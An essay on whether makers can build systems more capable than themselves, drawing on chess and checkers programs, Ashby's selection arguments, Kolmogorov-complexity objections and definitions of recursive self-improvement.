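# Can makers build systems more capable than themselves? Tools, division of labour and repeated improvement

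## What it means to build something beyond one's own capacity

Since before computers existed, people have disputed whether a maker can produce something that does intellectual work better than the maker can. The maker may be a person, a group or a machine, and the work may be calculation, design, proof or playing games. Computers provided test cases, and the question now matters in practice because AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones.

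Chess was an early test case. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) worked out how a general-purpose computer could choose its moves. The program lists every legal move, every reply and so on to a fixed depth, scores the resulting positions with a formula, and picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. In *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*, a short piece for *Scientific American*, Shannon (1950) wrote that such a machine "might well defeat the program designer".

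A programmer might write a chess program and then lose to it. Shannon saw that whether the programmer has built something beyond their own capacity depends on how the two are compared. The designer knows the program's rules and can work out by hand any move it will choose, so in a sense can play equally well. Given equal time, though, the machine might play the stronger game. Looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions, which would take a person some 32 years for a single move, at one position per second without sleep. The programmer can therefore match the program with unlimited time and patience, but loses when a chess clock is running.

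So a definition of "capacity" needs a time limit and a list of permitted help. Unaided capacity is what a maker can do without tools, helpers or stored knowledge, and aided capacity is what the same maker can do with those available at the time. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a formal study of how much work systems need to reach a result, calls this choice the system boundary. Setting it means deciding which parts belong to the thing being compared and keeping to that decision. People often shift the boundary without noticing. For example, someone who says that a language model (an AI system trained to predict text) "knows" a fact may mean the trained network alone, or the network plus the software that prompts it, checks its answers and makes it try again.

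It can also be unclear who counts as the maker. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) describes 34 chess programs written by coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. Acher prompted the agents, installed missing software and reported errors, but did not tell them which chess algorithms to use. The best programs reached roughly 1900 to 2100 on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

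Whether these programs play better than their maker depends on who counts as the maker. If it is Acher, the comparison is with Acher's own chess. If it is the language model, the comparison is with a model choosing moves by itself, which models have done badly. Of those that *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated, only OpenAI's o3, on its low setting, played better than the average user of the website chess.com, whose rating is about 611. Subtracting 611 from 1900 would not measure the improvement, since the models differ and an Elo rating only has meaning within the pool of players that produced it. Still, a language model that writes a chess program probably ends up with something that plays much better than it does. The maker could also be the community of chess programmers whose published methods the agents used. By that comparison the new programs are unremarkable, because the community's own program,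 Stockfish, plays far better. The maker is even harder to identify for one agent's program, because early drafts quietly called an existing chess library to do the chess.

### Ways of exceeding a maker

A product can surpass its maker in several ways, some of which matter more to the dispute than others. The simplest is speed, where a program does what its programmer could do, but sooner. Another is scale, or how much work gets done. Acher produced the 34 chess programs, which span 17 programming languages, on one workstation in about two and a half months. Very few programmers could have written all of them in that time, though many could have written one.

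Reliability is easy to underrate. Shannon listed several advantages of a chess machine that do not depend on cleverness: it does not blunder through inattention, skip the analysis because a move feels right, grow careless when winning or give up when losing. A program that applied its designer's rules and looked as many moves ahead as its designer, without lapses, would beat the designer over a long match through reliability alone.

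Quality of judgement is harder to establish. Shannon's formula for scoring chess positions gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracted half a point for each weak pawn and added a tenth of a point for each available move. Shannon described some of these weights as rough guesses. The program therefore used a simplified form of its designer's judgement, and any superiority came from applying it to a billion positions. Shannon compared the result to a beginner who has learned a few principles and has enormous energy for calculation. By contrast, in one experiment that Shannon cites, a chess master considered 44 positions in all when choosing a move.

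In a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), distinguished between beating a designer and outplaying one. A machine may beat its designer by analysing more variations. Ashby was interested in whether it could outplay the designer, which requires better judgement and a depth of strategy that the designer lacks. According to the editor's introduction to a reprint of Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), the earlier paper's answer was that a machine can come to show more design than its designer put in, if the designer builds it to use information from its own experience. The true designer is then the person together with the environment, which raises the question of who the maker is.

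A program of roughly this kind soon existed. In 1959 Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. Samuel gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without specifying how much each one mattered or even whether it was good or bad. The program learned the weights through play, whereas Shannon had chosen the weights for his program himself. This is closer to outplaying the programmer, but it is unclear how much of the program's advantage came from judgement, because it also calculated ahead faster than Samuel could.

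One way to separate better judgement from more calculation is to hold the amount of work fixed. Sunehag uses "grasp" for the performance a system can reach at each level of work, given the same outside information, and "grind" for success that a system with little grasp achieves through a great deal of work. Ashby's question could then be tested by having the program and its designer each examine 44 positions and comparing the moves they choose. The program outplays the designer only if its moves are still better; otherwise, its wins came from extra calculation. However, earlier calculation can turn into something that later works like judgement. Sunehag points to a neural network that learned from the move values a chess engine had calculated and can now play strongly without searching when it picks a move. A win by brute calculation is therefore weak evidence of better judgement, though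 the calculation may supply material from which somebody can build it.

### Three claims

Much of the argument over makers and products runs together three claims, which need different evidence:

1. The unaided claim: a product can exceed what its maker can do alone.
2. The aided claim: a product can exceed what its maker could do with all the tools, helpers and knowledge available when building it.
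3. The compounding claim: such steps can form a chain in which each one makes the next easier.

The unaided claim is the weakest. On speed and reliability almost any calculator satisfies it, and serious disagreement starts with judgement.

In the aided claim, the words "when building it" limit the maker's tools to those that existed before the product. Once the product exists, the maker can use it to do at least as well as the product on the product's own task, so counting it as one of the maker's tools would make the claim false by definition. Even with the product excluded, the aided claim can fail where the unaided claim holds. For example, a hobbyist today might write a chess program that beats them every time but is much weaker than the hobbyist using Stockfish on the same laptop.

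In the case of the programmer who lost to their own chess program, the unaided claim is true but the compounding claim is false, however many games the program wins. Shannon considered the machine's chief weakness to be that it does not learn from its mistakes and improves only when somebody improves the program. Skill at chess is of little use for writing chess programs, so a programmer who wants a better second version faces much the same job as before, with the first version useful mainly as a practice opponent.

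### Amplification, iteration and recursion

Intelligence amplification means using devices, methods or organisation to increase what people can achieve intellectually. Ashby took the idea from machinery. A workman in the 1950s might have a thousand horsepower available while his muscles supplied a tenth of one. An amplifier of the same ratio would let a person of ordinary intelligence apply an IQ of a million to a problem. The figure is only rhetorical, since IQ does not multiply like horsepower, but Ashby was serious about wanting a device that takes in a little intelligence and gives out a lot.

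Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, focused on the person using the equipment. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) set out a research programme for this, and *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) defined its goal as a greater capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for one's needs and find solutions. Both quicker and better understanding counted. On this view, the capacity that rises is that of the person and the equipment together. Ashby's device could solve a problem that its builders never came to understand, which would meet only part of Engelbart's goal.

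Iterated improvement means repeatedly changing a system, testing it and keeping the better versions. Samuel's learning program is an example. Shannon raised the idea of another, a higher-level program that would adjust the scoring formula according to the results of games, though he thought it impractical with the methods then known. Both kinds of program can keep improving for a long time without human intervention, but they don't get better at improving, because the procedure that makes the adjustments stays the same however well the program plays.

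Recursive improvement is repeated improvement in which each better version also improves the process that makes the next one. Sunehag makes this precise with two conditions, both of which must hold from one generation to the next. The current system must contribute to producing its successor, and the successor must then be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

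This definition does not imply that improvement can continue without limit. Suppose the size of each improvement and the outside information are fixed, and work is counted in whole steps. If the first improvement takes 1,000 steps, each later one must take at least one step fewer than the one before, and none can take less than one, so the work can fall at most 999 times. A longer run requires larger gains for the same work, or a change in what counts as a comparable gain or in the information supplied. Sunehag also constructs a very modest example of recursive improvement, in which a program looks up words in an unsorted catalogue and, as it searches, sorts the entries into groups that it keeps. Over a finite series of requests, each round makes two more words quick to find and takes less work than the one before.

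The definition also does not require a program that rewrites its own code. Methods, software libraries and findings from many contributors can make later advances easier across a whole field, even when those advances do not all build on one original system. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, makes a similar point about AI systems that do AI research, whose improvements compound across systems rather than within one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses "full recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that could fully build their own successors, where one model helps to train a different, later model.

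The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) has spread without an agreed definition. In November 2026 the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) noticed an OpenAI article that used the initials without explaining them. Sunehag measures every generation against one fixed standard, whereas Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that change the standard along with themselves, and they count nearly all the work in their survey as bounded refinement. Two people using different definitions can therefore disagree about whether recursion has begun at the same laboratory.

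Fast progress does not establish the compounding claim either. If one advance takes 10 researchers a year and a later, comparable one takes 40 researchers six months, the second takes half the time but twice the labour, 20 researcher-years instead of 10. Progress has sped up even though each step has become harder. Sunehag argues that AI development could follow this pattern as it draws on more people, machines and shared knowledge.

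### Where people disagree

Some critics deny that a product can exceed even its maker's unaided capacity when that capacity is judgement. They hold that a product contains only what somebody put into it, so any extra ability it appears to have must have come from the maker or from a source the maker used. Ashby replied that a designer can use a small power of selection to start a much larger one. Other writers point to the history of tools, in which people used crude instruments to make finer ones, or to the division of labour, in which a group completes work that no member could do alone or even fully understand.

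People disagree about the compounding claim. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would go on to design still better ones. Sceptics expect the easy gains to run out, or slow inputs such as experiments to hold back everything else. A maker who wants a product with better judgement than their own must also be able to recognise good work, and people disagree about how far that is possible for work the maker could not have produced. AI development now offers evidence on all of these disputes, though the evidence is much stronger for the unaided claim than for compounding.

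## The case that a product cannot exceed its maker

The oldest objection to building something more capable than oneself is that whatever a thing has must come from its cause, and a cause, including a maker, cannot pass on what it lacks. Philosophers reasoned this way about God and the world long before anyone applied the idea to computers.

The classic statement of this view is in *Meditations* (1641), where Descartes argued that the total cause of a thing must contain "at least as much reality" as the thing itself, because any surplus in the effect would otherwise have come from nothing. By this rule, a stone can begin to exist only if it is produced by something that contains everything in the stone, in the same form or a higher one. Descartes then applied the rule to his own idea of an infinite being. He judged that a finite mind could not have produced this idea, and concluded that an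 infinite being exists and had put the idea in him.

"Reality" has a technical meaning here. *Descartes' Theory of Ideas*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Descartes recognised three levels of reality: infinite substance, which is God; finite substances, such as a mind or a body; and modes, which are ways for a substance to be, such as the shape of a body. Things on lower levels depend for their existence on things on higher levels. A programmer and a computer are both finite substances, so the principle doesn't rule out a programmer building a computer that plays chess better than the programmer does. Descartes did deny that any body can think, but he argued for that separately, from the difference between mind and body.

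Even if skill counted as a kind of reality, the principle would still apply to the effect's *total* cause, meaning everything that contributed to it. For a chess program, this includes the programmer, the programmer's teachers, the computer and every game the program learned from. A product could fall short of all of these combined and still far exceed the person who built it.

Descartes's critics objected that flies and plants come from sun, rain and earth, which are lifeless. He answered that ignorance of what causes flies is no reason to doubt a self-evident principle. He was right about flies, which come from other flies, but the origin of life itself would be just as good a counterexample. And if every apparent counterexample is taken as evidence of an undiscovered, richer cause, no observation can count against the principle, and nobody can use it to predict what a given maker is able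 to build.

The argument from design needs a similar premise. William Paley, an English clergyman, argued in 1802 that living things, like watches, must have a designer. *Teleonomy*, a paper on the idea of purpose in biology, states his premise as the claim that no other cause is sufficient to produce the appearance of purpose. Darwin supplied another cause, natural selection, which involves no designer. David Hume had already weakened the inference in a passage that Quotewise reproduces. Hume wrote that anyone who admires a fine ship forms an exalted idea of the carpenter, and is then surprised to find "a stupid mechanic who imitated others" and copied an art that many people had improved over ages of trial and error. A good ship is therefore evidence of considerable intelligence somewhere in its history, but not necessarily in the person who built it. In this report's terms, the ship exceeds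 the carpenter's unaided capacity but falls within his aided capacity.

### Lovelace, Wiener and Samuel

The version about computers goes back to 1843, when Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In her view, it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate new truths.

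Lovelace denied the engine only the power to originate, and accepted that it could be more reliable than any person and produce results that no person could. In the same notes she pointed out that the engine could work through a formula that nobody had worked through before, and that some valuable results might be out of reach by hand. Her example was the motion of the moon. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for it, but their results agreed exactly for only 101 and differed even in sign for 14. She thought that most such discrepancies came from errors of calculation, which the engine would remove.

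Babbage's calculating engine illustrates how much a machine can surprise people without originating anything. *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation* describes the engine producing a series of numbers, each larger by one than the last. An observer could watch a hundred million terms and feel sure of the rule. Then the engine gives 100,010,002 where the rule predicts 100,000,002, and a new rule takes over, which fails after 2,761 terms. Babbage insisted that the jump followed from the machine's original setting as necessarily as every other number did, and that somebody could have known of it from the start.

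In 1950 Alan Turing discussed the remark as "Lady Lovelace's Objection", in a passage that Quotewise's *Ada Lovelace* quotes. Turing thought that people who deny that machines can surprise us falsely assume that a mind given a fact immediately knows all the consequences of that fact. This is probably the best short reply to the objection, and the mathematical version of the argument has the same problem.

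The dispute became a direct exchange in the journal *Science* in 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it" and argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His main example was a learning checkers program like Samuel's. He conceded that the program could weigh only the factors its programmer had listed, but held that it showed originality in its tactics and even in the weights it settled on. He also conceded that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build eventually, but he worried that they might do so only long after the machine had finished, like a driver who works out what the car is doing after it has hit a wall.

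Samuel himself replied, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the key sentences. He argued that a machine "is not a genie". It has no will, and apart from the odd malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he said, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

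Samuel's statement is consistent with the fact that his own program had learned to beat him, because he denied only that machines have purposes of their own, not that they could outperform people. In comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) credited computers with a million times the speed of the brain and expected them to take over many tasks once thought to belong to people. He still complained that Wiener's followers were doing science a disservice by blaming the computer for human failings. So although Samuel gave the bluntest statement of the position, he accepted the unaided claim, at least for many tasks, and his real disagreement with Wiener was over control and danger.

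To "put in" a result can mean supplying the result itself or supplying a procedure for finding it. Samuel put in a procedure for finding good weights, not the weights themselves. Journalists of the period tended to overlook this difference. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, told readers of *Fortune* that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". That is true, but the theorems of geometry are also logical consequences of a few axioms, and a student can memorise the axioms without knowing geometry. An article in Creative Computing (1977) called it wrong to conclude that a computer can be no more intelligent than its programmer, because a suitable program responds to clues from its task, diagnoses its own failures and changes itself. Much of what goes into such a program is data that the programmer never saw.

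### The argument from complexity

A mathematical version of the objection avoids vague words like "reality" and "put in". In this version the maker is a program, and the product is whatever the program prints or turns into.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that prints x and stops. Choosing another language changes K(x) by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

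The first million decimal digits of pi occupy about 3.3 million bits when written out. But a program that calculates them from a standard formula might fit into 200 characters, or 1,600 bits, in which case their complexity is at most 1,600 bits. A million digits from a ten-sided die would look much the same, but almost certainly no short program produces them. The proof is by counting. There are 2^n strings of n bits and fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than 10 bits. By this measure, random strings are the most complex objects.

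The first result is that a program's output can't be more complex than the program, except by a constant:

K(output) ≤ K(program) + c

This is because the shortest description of the program, followed by an instruction to run it, is a description of the output. The instruction has the same length, c, whatever the program is.

The second result extends this to closed deterministic systems, which take in nothing from outside and in which each state determines the next. The starting state, the rule and the number t are enough to describe the state after t steps. The complexity of that later state is therefore at most that of the start and the rule, plus the bits needed to write down t, which is about 40 bits for a trillion steps. Apart from these few bits, the system cannot raise its own complexity, however long it runs.

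This holds even when the output seems far more complex than the program that produced it. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, one estimate of the number that have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner of a long competition among them. The winner might be very intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the program's, because "run this tournament and print the winner" describes it completely.

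The third result shows that a program's length limits how much of the halting problem it can solve. The halting problem is to decide, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs, but one might do it for all programs up to some size. Suppose a solver answers correctly for every program of up to N bits and returns an error for anything longer. Somebody can then write a new program that feeds the solver every program up to the limit, runs the ones that will stop, notes what each prints, and prints the first string missing from the list. No program of N bits or fewer prints that string, so the new program must be longer than N bits. But it consists only of the solver and some fixed extra code, so N is smaller than the length of the solver plus a constant.

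Together, these theorems give the argument against self-improvement. A closed system can't raise its complexity, and its complexity limits which halting problems it can solve. The argument's conclusion is that such a system can't make itself more capable and must take in information from the world to grow. This is the most rigorous form of the claim that nothing comes out of a system that nobody put in, and each theorem behind it is correct.

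### Why more complexity is not more ability

Yudkowsky rejects the conclusion because it mistakes an upper limit on ability for a measure of ability. Even if a solver for size N must have complexity of about N or more, adding complexity doesn't necessarily make a solver better. For example, if a programmer attaches a file of a billion coin flips to a chess program, the program's complexity rises by about a billion bits, but its play stays the same.

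A system can also become much more capable without becoming more complex, because actual systems are nowhere near the limit set by the theorem. Consider a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape for memory and a fixed number of internal states. The theorem allows a machine with 500 states to solve the halting problem for machines of up to about 500 states. Yudkowsky says he would "drop dead of shock" if any 500-state machine solved it for all machines of up to 50 states.

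The underlying problem is that Kolmogorov complexity ignores time. A program that would need a billion years to print an answer counts as already containing it. As Shannon's chess example showed, capacity has no clear meaning without a time limit. A chess program could spend a week working out the correct result of every position with five pieces left on the board, using only the rules, and store the results in a table. Its complexity would hardly change, but under a time limit it would now play those endings perfectly and beat the version from a week earlier.

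Checkers shows how large the difference can be between having information and working out what follows from it. The rules fit on a page, and they determine the result of perfect play. In 2007 a group led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta proved that this result is a draw, after a calculation that had begun in 1989. The finding added no information to the rules in the technical sense, but no checkers player had been able to prove it.

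Yudkowsky also gives a more extravagant example, in which a person with unlimited computing power writes a 400-bit program that simulates a whole universe. Life evolves in it, then intelligence, then a civilisation of minds that spreads over many galaxies and shares what it learns. By the strict measure, that civilisation contains only 400 bits. The program's author contains far more, because picking out one particular human brain from all the possible ones takes an enormous number of bits. The maker is therefore much more complex than the product in this sense, but far less capable. Nobody knows whether such a short program exists, but the example only has to be coherent to show that greater complexity does not guarantee greater capability. Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that whatever builds a mind must by definition be at least as smart as that mind, since it would imply that Einstein's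 mother was a remarkable physicist.

Another form of the argument uses information theory. In *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?*, published in Mind Matters, the engineer Eric Holloway relies on the data processing inequality. Under this inequality, processing a dataset X cannot increase the information it carries about a quantity Y. Holloway argues that because AI is a form of processing, it can only preserve or lose the information in its data, so unlimited self-improvement is impossible.

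The inequality is sound, and for some questions it is decisive. If Y is tomorrow's temperature in Lima, studying last year's records can't reveal more about it than the records contain. But if Y is the best move in a chess position, the rules and the position already determine it, so finding it requires a very long calculation but no more information. Holloway's argument therefore limits what a system can find out about the world, but not how well it reasons from the information it has. Holloway also forecast that AI would soon peak as processors stopped improving. AI has kept improving since then, but much of that progress came with larger datasets, so it doesn't test the inequality.

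### What the theorems do rule out

The theorems do set some limits. A system cut off from the world can't learn facts that its starting state doesn't settle, such as where in the universe it is or what lies in the next room. Its makers have to supply that data or give it a way to collect it. Similarly, a model that trains only on its own outputs, with no outside check, learns no new facts of this kind, though it may gain in other ways.

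The halting theorem also limits mathematics. The "busy beaver" number for a given number of states is the longest that any Turing machine with that many states can run and still eventually stop. Yudkowsky accepts that a sealed-off mind, however much it improved itself, should never be able to find this number for 100 states. He guesses that even humanity's descendants, with infinite time and space, might never agree on the number for machines with more than 15 or 20 states.

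Giving the system outside data would not obviously help with this second limit. Suppose a light in the sky flashed the answers to halting problems. An observer who couldn't already solve those problems could not tell whether the answers were right, and would trust them correctly only if it had, by luck, been built to do so. A closed system with unlimited memory could also write out every experience it might have and its reaction to each, and so learn whatever mathematics those experiences would have taught it. Outside data therefore provides facts but in principle adds little to the power to reason, which is where its supporters most need it to help.

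In practice, these limits leave makers a lot of room to build systems more capable than themselves. Human engineers and their products are not closed systems, and the products take in text, measurements and test results. The limit on mathematical ability also applies to people, assuming that a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Under that limit, a machine could not solve every problem of a certain size, but this is no reason to think that it cannot surpass its makers.

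### A threshold for makers

A more cautious version of the objection applies only to simple makers. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed it in the late 1940s for automata that assemble other machines from a stock of parts. He held that automata below a certain level of "complication", by which he meant roughly the number of parts, can only build things less complicated than themselves. Once above that level, they can build copies of themselves or even things more complicated than themselves. Everyday machinery suggests that the limit applies to all makers. A machine tool is more complicated than the bolts it cuts, and it seems that a builder must always contain a full plan of its product as well as the equipment to carry it out.

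Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine has four components: a tape that describes a machine, a constructor that builds what the tape describes, a copier that duplicates the tape, and a controller. The controller first has the constructor build the new machine, then has the copier duplicate the tape, and puts the duplicate into the new machine. If the tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, the result is a complete copy of the original, with its own tape. The tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress, because the machine follows the tape as instructions and then separately copies it without interpreting it.

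If somebody adds the plan of a further device to the tape, the machine will build a copy of itself with the device attached, so the product will have more parts than its maker had. This shows that complication need not always decline, though a machine with more parts is not necessarily a better one. The result is consistent with the theorems on Kolmogorov complexity because the plan of the extra device was already on the tape, but it does not explain who wrote that plan. Von Neumann observed that a random change to the tape would pass to later generations, but most random changes do harm.

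Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, suggested a threshold for intelligence in a 1966 article that Scientific American has since quoted. He wrote that the programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, but that "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin once people had devised programs with a real capacity to improve themselves. Minsky expected that people would eventually build machines that passed this threshold.

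In *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, published on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly uses "up-creation" for making something greater than its maker. He thinks evolution proves that this can happen, since a process with no intelligence produced intelligent animals. But a mind may need a minimum level of intelligence to produce a better mind, and Kelly asks whether people have reached it. A frog certainly couldn't do it, and a chimpanzee probably couldn't. People assume that they can, but Kelly suspects they are confusing the ability to imagine a greater mind with the ability to build one, and humans may have only the first.

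That is a fair challenge, because logic doesn't guarantee that humans lie above the line. The evidence Kelly offered for doubt is now out of date, though. He described the record of AI as "negative and bleak", and the one promising sign he saw was Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He discounted even that because Kasparov had been rattled by a move he took for a human's. No human player can now compete with the best chess programs. This shows that people can build something with better judgement than theirs in a field they once thought demanded the highest intelligence, although chess is only one skill and doesn't show that they can build a mind superior in every respect.

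According to Kelly, humans either fall short of the threshold or have passed it and can reach every possible mind through a chain of successors. He calls belief in the second possibility an act of faith. But people might instead build a mind better than their own that then fails to build a better one, or a chain might stop after ten steps. Passing a threshold once would support the unaided claim, and perhaps the aided claim, but it would not settle whether improvement compounds.

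The comparison with the frog also depends on who the maker is. Kelly writes of the human mind "collectively", and his argument needs that word, because a single person who grew up without language, writing or tools would probably do little better than the chimpanzee at designing a chess program. If there is a threshold, the maker that has passed it may be a society with several thousand years of stored knowledge.

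## The case from search and selection

Von Neumann's machine could build something with more parts than itself, but only if its tape already held the plan. Ashby explained how a machine could arrive at a plan that nobody had written. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* he argued that solving a problem means selecting an answer from a set of possibilities, and that a designer can select a device which then does most of the selecting.

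Producing possible answers is easy. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 takes about 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50^13 possible strings, or about 2^73, so 73 binary digits are enough to specify the equation. Ashby treated a gas molecule's turns to the left or right after each collision as binary digits. He calculated that the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than 100,000 times a second. This doesn't show mathematical ability, because they produce each false equation of the same length just as often. A child who doodles formulas writes fewer kinds of formula after learning some mathematics, because the child now rejects the wrong ones.

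Ashby knew of the objection that such a device could select only what its designer had built it to select, and he thought it plausible enough to need a careful answer.

### How a small choice can control a large one

Ashby compared the objection to one a medieval engineer might have made. Knowing only levers, cogs and pulleys, the engineer could say correctly that no machine gives out more work than a man puts in, and might conclude that no machine could ever amplify a man's power. Yet a stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running. The stoker uses a little muscular energy to lift coal into the furnace, and the burning coal releases far more energy, which drives the machinery. Energy is conserved at both stages, but the second amount is much larger because it comes from the coal.

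Selection can also work in two stages. A gardener picks a sieve, and the sieve then separates the stones from the soil. Ashby gives a numerical example in which a man needs a plumber and knows of only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. The man's one-bit selection has therefore led to a 15.6-bit selection of the same plumber.

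This answers the objection logically, but it is a weak example of a product exceeding its maker. The directory corresponds to the coal, and somebody had to compile it. The man could have used it to look up the number himself. In this report's terms, the secretary's selection exceeds the man's unaided capacity but not his aided capacity. A machine that finds an answer nobody has written down would be a better example.

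Ashby had built one, the Homeostat, described in full in *Design for a Brain* (1952). It has four connected units, each with a needle, and a disturbance to one needle tends to move the others. The goal is for all four needles to stay steady at the centre. If they drift too far, a switch changes the electrical connections, and it keeps changing them until the needles settle. The machine had about 300,000 combinations of settings. Ashby had taken the settings from a table of random numbers, without working out which combinations would succeed.

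Picking one particular combination out of 300,000 is an 18-bit selection. The Homeostat's task was easier, since many combinations would do. If one in a thousand kept the needles steady, for example, finding one would be a selection of about 10 bits. Ashby also changed the problem after building the machine. In one demonstration he joined two needles with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, and the Homeostat searched until it found settings that kept them steady.

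Ashby then proved a general version. Suppose a machine keeps changing at random whenever it fails to meet a goal. Because it leaves every state that misses the goal, it can settle permanently only in a state that meets it. He concluded that such systems are "not bounded by the powers of their designers". The proof takes only a few lines, but it does not show that a given machine will ever settle or how long that might take, which is most of the practical difficulty.

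### Whether chance can supply information

One objection is that the designer also chose the random settings, so the variation still comes from the designer. Ashby replied that the designer could connect the machine to a natural source of noise, such as a faulty vacuum tube. In his 1952 paper on the chess player, he had similarly argued that the machine would try ways of playing that the designer had not thought of and keep those that produced better results.

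Ashby also presented the idea at the 1952 Macy conference, one of a series of meetings where mathematicians, engineers and biologists developed cybernetics. Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with both Wiener and von Neumann, and Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that random variation adds no information. If they were right, a noise source could not give the machine anything its designer had left out.

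A random source produces many bits, but those bits have no connection with which chess moves are good, and a machine that simply chose its moves from them would never stop playing badly. The useful information comes from the results of the games. Ashby's 1956 paper explains this by comparing selection to receiving a message. Each candidate gets a signal of "reject" or "accept", and one can calculate how much information those signals carry.

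If a game ends in a win or a loss, its result carries at most one bit. It carries a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. In general, if the chance of winning is p, the average information per game is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The result of a game carries 1 bit of information for a player who wins half the time, 0.47 bits for one who wins one game in ten, and 0.08 bits for one who wins one in a hundred. A million even games can therefore supply up to a million bits that the designer never had, while a million games against an opponent the player beats once in a hundred supply about 81,000. For comparison, the handful of weights in Shannon's chess formula would fit into fewer than 100 bits. Because even games supply the most information, a program has one reason to practise against itself, where its opponent is always about equally strong.

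These figures are upper limits. A loss after 40 moves does not show which move was the mistake, and a program may be unable to store or use much of the information in the results.

The source of the information also depends on the opponent. If the program plays against people, it picks up some of their skill through the results of the games, and the true designer is the programmer together with the environment, as Ashby held. If it plays only against itself, the results follow from the rules, the program and any random numbers it uses, so the theorems about Kolmogorov complexity still apply. In that case, the program gains the output of a calculation that its designer had no time to do.

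### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, had already suggested building a machine that learns most of what it needs. He thought a program that could converse well might need about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, some 60 people would need 50 years to write that much by hand, even if they threw nothing away. He proposed programming a child's mind instead and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that people would have to write only a small part.

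Turing saw the same limit on feedback as in the calculation for games. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, he wrote, the pupil receives at most about one bit of information from each. A child who had to discover the text of a poem this way, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted the machine to understand instructions in some language as well, because an instruction can carry many more bits than a reward or punishment.

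Turing did not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would try one, see how well it learned and then try another. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would help. He also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil. The teacher therefore needs to know how to teach and recognise progress, but does not need to be able to write down what the pupil eventually knows.

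### Three game programs

Samuel's checkers program, which learned to beat him, could get feedback from almost every move, not just from the result of each game. It scored a position with its formula, then looked several moves ahead and scored the positions that could follow. If the score from looking ahead differed from the original score, the formula had probably misjudged the position, so the program adjusted the formula's weights to reduce the difference.

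Samuel also had two versions of the program play each other, one adjusting its weights during the game and the other keeping them fixed. If the changing version won, the fixed one adopted its weights. If the changing version failed repeatedly, usually three times, the program set that version's most important weight to zero, in case small adjustments could no longer improve its play.

The program played better than its designer could unaided, but he was not a strong player, and it remained far below the best players. In 1962 it won a well-publicized game against Robert Nealey, a former Connecticut champion. In 1966 a later version played four games against each of two of the world's best players, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight.

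IBM's Deep Blue is a stronger case because it beat Kasparov, the world champion. Yudkowsky used it in a 2008 post, *Building Something Smarter*, to argue that there is nothing paradoxical about people making something better than themselves. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) gives the fullest version of the argument. There are far too many chess positions for Deep Blue's programmers to have entered the move they thought best for each one. Even if they had, the machine's moves would have been no stronger than theirs, and they could not have beaten Kasparov. Instead, they specified a test of whether a move tended to lead to positions that count as wins under the rules. The machine then calculated the connection between moves and outcomes more accurately than they could.

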